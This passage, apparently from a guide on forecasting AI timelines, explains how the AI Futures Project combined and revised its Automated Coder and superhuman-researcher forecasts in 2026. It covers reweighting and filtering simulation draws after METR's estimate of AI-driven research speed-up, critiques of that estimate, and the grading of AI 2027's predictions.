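If each of Tadepalli's draws took its efficiency growth from one of the four sources instead of from their pooled distribution, about 26% of draws, up from 18%, would have efficiency growth too slow to meet the efficiency condition under any staff growth in the range. But more draws would also have growth fast enough to meet it comfortably, so the share meeting the condition would be about 57%, almost the same as the published 56%.

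### Three methods, one set of guesses

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to mix three ways of setting the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The first uses the time horizon and the second coding uplift. The third uses the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extrapolates this trend to a guess at the revenue such a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder milestone.

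Each forecaster chose their own weights and put the most on uplift. Revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability than the time horizon.

The revenue method combines extrapolation with judgement. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expect growth to slow and use five- to sevenfold a year as their median. If the milestone required 30 times today's revenue (an invented figure), that judgement alone would make the date three to eight months later.

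With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident in the result. Mixing the methods' forecasts doesn't add that confidence by itself. If all three methods give the same distribution, their mixture is that same distribution, whatever the weights. Any extra confidence has to come from a separate argument that the methods' errors are unlikely to coincide.

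The strength of that argument depends on how much the methods share. All three feed into one model, with the same projections of compute and staff and the same account of how AI speeds up research. In the running example, they estimate D in three ways and then divide each estimate by the same g. Suppose three methods each give a median of 5 years and the forecaster averages them on a log scale.

| Methods and their errors | 80% interval |
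|---|---|
| One method | 2.2 to 11.2 years |
| Three methods, all errors independent | 3.1 to 7.9 years |
| Three methods, one shared g | 2.8 to 8.8 years |
| Three methods, one shared g, errors in D correlated at 0.7 | 2.4 to 10.5 years |

The last row is what you would expect if one person chose all the inputs and tended to be too optimistic, or too pessimistic, about all of them. The correlation of 0.7 is a guess, but at that level three methods that agree are hardly better than one.

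The project acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model first. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out the dates in his head. Deliberate matching is therefore unlikely, but someone who expects an Automated Coder soon will still tend to choose a high present uplift and a low revenue requirement. The agreement between the methods also doesn't settle the dispute about the time-horizon curve. In December, switching to exponential growth moved Kokotajlo's date by five years, so the time-horizon method probably agrees with the others only if growth accelerates.

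Differences between the forecasters are also informative. Their final views on the Automated Coder, as Lifland and colleagues published them in August, were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

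These three forecasters work together and use the same model and the same three methods, yet their medians are more than two years apart and their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. In this forecast, the date seems to depend more on who is forecasting than on which method they use. When a reader of Lifland and colleagues' update pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for TED-AI had not converged over the years, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

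Evidence about the shared part of the model arrived within three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research. All three methods share that component, so their agreement on a date could not have revealed the error.

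Before publishing, a forecaster can check for this kind of dependence by changing a shared input, such as the growth of compute, and seeing whether all the methods' dates move together. The forecaster can also have a different person set each method's inputs without seeing the others' results. If the dates still agree, that is much better evidence.

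## Revising and testing the forecast as events arrive

News may contradict part of the forecast long before the training run happens. The forecaster can respond by changing an input's range, by dropping or reweighting the draws that conflict with the news, or by changing the formula. A new measurement of one input usually calls for a new range. Reweighting is more useful when the news is about something that depends on several inputs. If hardly any draws fit the news, the formula may be wrong.

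### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose two years pass in the running example without the training run happening. The forecaster deletes the roughly 7% of draws that gave a date within those two years. The median of the remaining draws is about 5.3 years after the start, which was the 54th percentile of the original draws.

| Years without the training run | Draws deleted | Median, counted from the start | Median wait still to come |
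|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 7% | 5.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 5 | 50% | 7.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 87% | 12.8 years | 2.8 years |

The median date moves later as long as the event hasn't happened, even if the original forecast was good. The remaining wait shrinks at first but eventually grows, because the draws in which the event still hasn't happened after ten years mostly combine a large distance to cover with slow growth.

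Draws that never reach the target have to stay in the forecast, since nothing has contradicted them. If they make up 15% of the original draws, their share rises to 16% after two years without the run and to 57% after ten.

Two uneventful years are weak evidence about the inputs. Among the surviving draws, the median of D rises only from 3 to 3.15, and the median of g falls only from 0.60 to 0.59. A forecaster who had also measured growth would know much more. If the largest run had grown by only 0.4 factors of ten a year and the forecaster expected that to continue, the median forecast would move to 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years after the start.

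### Weighting draws by how well they fit

Most evidence is too uncertain to rule draws out, so the forecaster multiplies each draw's weight by the estimated probability of seeing that evidence if the draw were true. The forecaster then rescales the weights to total 100%, sorts the draws by date and adds up their weights in that order. The new median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%. Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses this method to adjust for past training runs.

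Suppose a new measurement puts g at 1.2, twice the forecaster's median of 0.6, with an 80% error range from 0.8 to 1.8. The forecaster's own range, 0.4 to 0.9, has the same ratio of top to bottom, so the two estimates get equal weight. The reweighted draws centre on √(0.6 × 1.2) = 0.85, and the median wait falls from 5 years to 3.5. Keeping only the draws with g very close to 1.2 would give a median of 2.5 years, but that treats the measurement as exact.

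Reweighting makes the simulation less precise because a minority of draws ends up with most of the weight. The equivalent number of equally weighted draws is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 3,900.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project used all of these methods within a year. In April it mainly changed inputs. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements that showed a faster trend, and new models were keeping up with it. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

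Part of Kokotajlo's change came from another input, the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, which he lowered from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each takes four months. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new data points behind the shorter doubling time. Using it for both inputs counts the same evidence twice, unless the model is more useful than its measured time horizon suggests.

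The dates changed much less in August, when the group added coding uplift and revenue to its methods. Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as "slightly shorter". Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved roughly half a year earlier, to November 2027 and January 2030.

The November revision was much larger. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. 80% of the rise from 1x to 1.9x gives an AI speed-up of about 1.7x, which Lifland and colleagues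 used.

The forecasters left the model and its input ranges unchanged and kept only the simulations that matched this estimate, which were fewer than 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months away. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

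The group then added a second condition, that the speed-up had been 1.2x in May 2026, and the forecast dates became later. If AI's contribution (the speed-up minus one) rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, it doubled about every 3.3 months. That is extremely fast, but most simulations that met only the November condition were accelerating even faster. An earlier data point can therefore change a forecast a great deal when the forecast depends on how fast something is rising.

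The group also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match a 1.7x speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The update's six authors all concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The simpler methods support that conclusion fairly well, but they rely heavily on information from Anthropic, so a fault in that information could affect several of them.

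### Why filtering down to rare draws is fragile

The most obvious problem is that few draws are left. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 draws meet a condition, fewer than 400 remain, and the sampling error in the median will be roughly five or more times as large as with all 10,000. Running more draws fixes this.

More seriously, the answer now depends on the extremes of the input ranges and on the links between inputs, which the forecaster may have chosen without much thought. In the running example, about 4% of draws have a g of at least 1.05. The table shows the result of keeping only those draws.

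| Correlation between ln(D) and ln(g) | Median wait, all draws | Median wait, draws with g of at least 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 5 years | 4.5 years |
| 0 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| −0.5 | 5 years | 1.4 years |

After filtering, a correlation that had no effect on the original median changes it by a factor of three.

Filtering also selects values for quantities that nobody measured, and checking those values is one of the best tests of a filtered forecast. In the AI Futures Project's median surviving simulation, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. If people who work with these systems think that is wrong, the simulation has the right speed-up for the wrong reason, and the dates that follow are unreliable.

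Finally, filtering assumes that the formula is right and that an unusual combination of inputs explains the evidence, but the formula may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 15% chance that the model was badly wrong, and that in this case a 1.7x speed-up had a 20% chance. If the model is right, the chance is 4%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should raise the chance that the model is wrong to

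(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.04) = 47%

The 20% is invented, but the calculation shows why the median of the surviving draws shouldn't be the whole forecast.

The AI Futures Project looked for faults in its model as well as better input values, but reached no strong conclusions. One possible fault is a change the group made a year earlier, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) assumed less help from AI before the full automation of coding. METR's estimate conflicts with this assumption, since it puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But the estimate doesn't show that the old model was right, because that model's higher speed-up came partly from a bug.

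### What the redactions leave out

Outsiders can check only part of the estimate because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, saying the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The published index supports a faster rate of progress, but the estimate depends on the method. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models gave 1.4x. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

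The 80% share is much harder to check because METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are redacted, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.) The forecast needs this share to estimate how much of the faster progress is caused by AI.

| Overall acceleration | Share due to AI | Speed-up from AI |
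|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 80% | 1.3x |
| 1.9x | 50% | 1.45x |
| 1.9x | 80% | 1.7x |
| 3x | 80% | 2.6x |

A forecaster should probably give the 80% considerable weight, since it is the judgement of well-informed people, but put a wide error range on it. Reweighting the draws across all the rows in this table would be better than filtering on 1.7x alone. METR itself would not be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x or 3x.

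### How much should the forecast have moved?

Cotra calculates what it would take to double the overall rate of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI does not speed up much, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms depend on both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. As the easier discoveries run out, the required labour speedup rises further, perhaps to ten times. Anthropic's staff reported about 12x in informal polls, which is surprisingly close to that estimate.

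Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), published twelve days after the AI Futures Project's update, argues that such figures are implausible. It calculates that making every researcher seven times as fast is worth as much as having about 7² = 49 times as many researchers. At that speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its research staff to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI rather than go back to an older model, GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 10% to 12% faster, although Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger.

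The OpenAI survey is useful evidence, but it doesn't directly test METR's estimate. It covers a different company, and it compares frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever that model already contributes. Researchers may also find it hard to imagine losing half their colleagues.

Tadepalli's other explanation is harder to dismiss because METR did not rule out faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. If that compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been about 1.24x as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so the two causes probably occurred together. Publishing how fast experiment compute grew would help settle this.

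METR examined AI's effect on AI research, but the AI Futures Project's model uses a formula to link that effect to a later milestone, TED-AI, which is AI that matches top experts at almost everything. When the forecaster filters on a research speed-up, the dates for TED-AI therefore move earlier too. Someone who thinks that other fields need data that is slow to collect should not accept that shift.

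Other forecasters moved in the same direction to differing degrees. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) describes a strong update towards shorter timelines, taking METR's findings at face value, and a more moderate update towards AI research that keeps accelerating by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and complains that people should have made a large part of this update months earlier, when the companies were describing their internal progress.

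Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trend itself. Naam extrapolated METR's benchmark measurements to September 2026 and got a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Data from inside OpenAI and Google imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. Some of this gap may not matter for a forecast, because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and a forecaster can set a requirement in terms of the benchmark. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the forecast growth rate is also too high, and changing the requirement won't correct it.

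### Scoring a forecast of a one-off date

A single outcome cannot show whether a 20% forecast was right, but it can help to choose between forecasters. Suppose one gives the training run a 7% chance of happening within two years and another gives it 50%. If two years pass without the run, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 93% chance and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of about 1.9. If the run does happen in that time, the evidence favours the second by a factor of about seven.

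Forecasters also need interim predictions, because waiting for the final date is too slow for most purposes. After Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the prediction more precisely and described the progress that would have to come first, so anyone could check before the deadline whether progress was falling behind the forecast. A simulation can easily supply such predictions, because every draw already includes intermediate values, such as the size of the largest run next year.

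The forecaster should say in advance what evidence will count for or against the forecast. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra's post describes it, applies if the company observes or expects a doubling of progress. That may be sensible for a safety policy, but it would be a poor test of a forecast, because the company's expectations alone can meet the threshold before any acceleration happens. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so it is safer to use several measures than one.

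With several interim predictions, the forecaster can check whether the intervals are wide enough. About eight out of ten 80% intervals should contain the true value. A forecaster whose intervals contain it only half the time would still get eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. Ten intervals are therefore a fairly good test if the predictions are independent, but they rarely are. A surprise in compute growth could affect spending, benchmark scores and the size of the largest run together, so ten related predictions may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

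Comparisons across forecasters have the same limitation. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to be wary of forecasts of slow progress, but they come from one unusually fast period, and many of the errors probably have the same cause.

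The size of training runs may be easier to forecast than most things about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that the largest run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest in Kumar and Manning's data was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The difference is about two months of growth at Epoch AI's rate. Nardo argues that the essay's political forecasts were mostly much less accurate, and that politics will increasingly affect how AI develops.

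### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for its authors to grade it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the forecast's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70% to 90%.

To turn a pace into dates, the forecaster divides the time from publication to each predicted event by the pace. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 1.75 and 2.75 years later. At a pace of 65%, these intervals become 2.7 and 4.2 years, so the events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The range of 70% to 90% puts the start between March and October 2027 and the end between April 2028 and March 2029. These dates assume a constant pace. In February, Lifland and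 Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff, and allowing for it moved their range from late 2027 through mid-2029 to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

A single percentage hides large differences between the predictions:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
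- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The growth of coding time horizons was at 104% of the predicted pace measured against a central run of the original model, but at 66% measured against the curve the authors had published, which contained an error.
- Compute growth was mostly on pace, but the authors' best guess was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

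The averaging method also affects the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the first method, which prevents a category with many similar predictions from dominating, but someone else could reasonably choose another.

The exercise grades a single scenario, which has no intervals to check outcomes against. Actual progress could run at 65% of the scenario's pace and still match the later medians that some of its authors held when they published it. To test those medians, the authors would also have needed to publish ranges for the interim measures.

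### Are these models worth building?

Some critics doubt that this kind of simulation should exist in its present form. Besides raising technical objections, titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* argues that people take weak models too seriously. A rough toy model does little harm if everyone treats it as one, but thousands of draws, polished charts and pages of documentation can make the same guesses look like research findings, and readers may base important decisions on them.

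In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters accept a few mistakes but deny that these make the model "bad". They argue that modelling exposes assumptions and helps people weigh them against each other. Someone who names a date by intuition also makes assumptions about growth rates and requirements, but nobody else can see them. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz similarly argues that few other claims about AI's future could survive such close examination, because most would quickly turn out to be made up.

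Events since then partly support both sides. Critics could find the bug in the original model because the code was public, and in November the forecasters could say exactly how little probability they had given to METR's estimate. An intuitive forecast of "around 2029" could not have failed so clearly. But publishing the code does little for the many readers who see only the headline date and never hear about the corrections.

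The elaborate part of the model also contributed less to the November conclusion than its complexity might suggest. Straight-line extrapolation of research taste already gave a date in the second half of 2027, and the forecasters did not adopt the simulation's February median as their own. Lifland and colleagues used the full model mainly to estimate what happens after AI takes over research, when automation changes the rate of progress and a simple trend line is no longer adequate. A simulation could add the most for that period, but there is also very little data to check it against.
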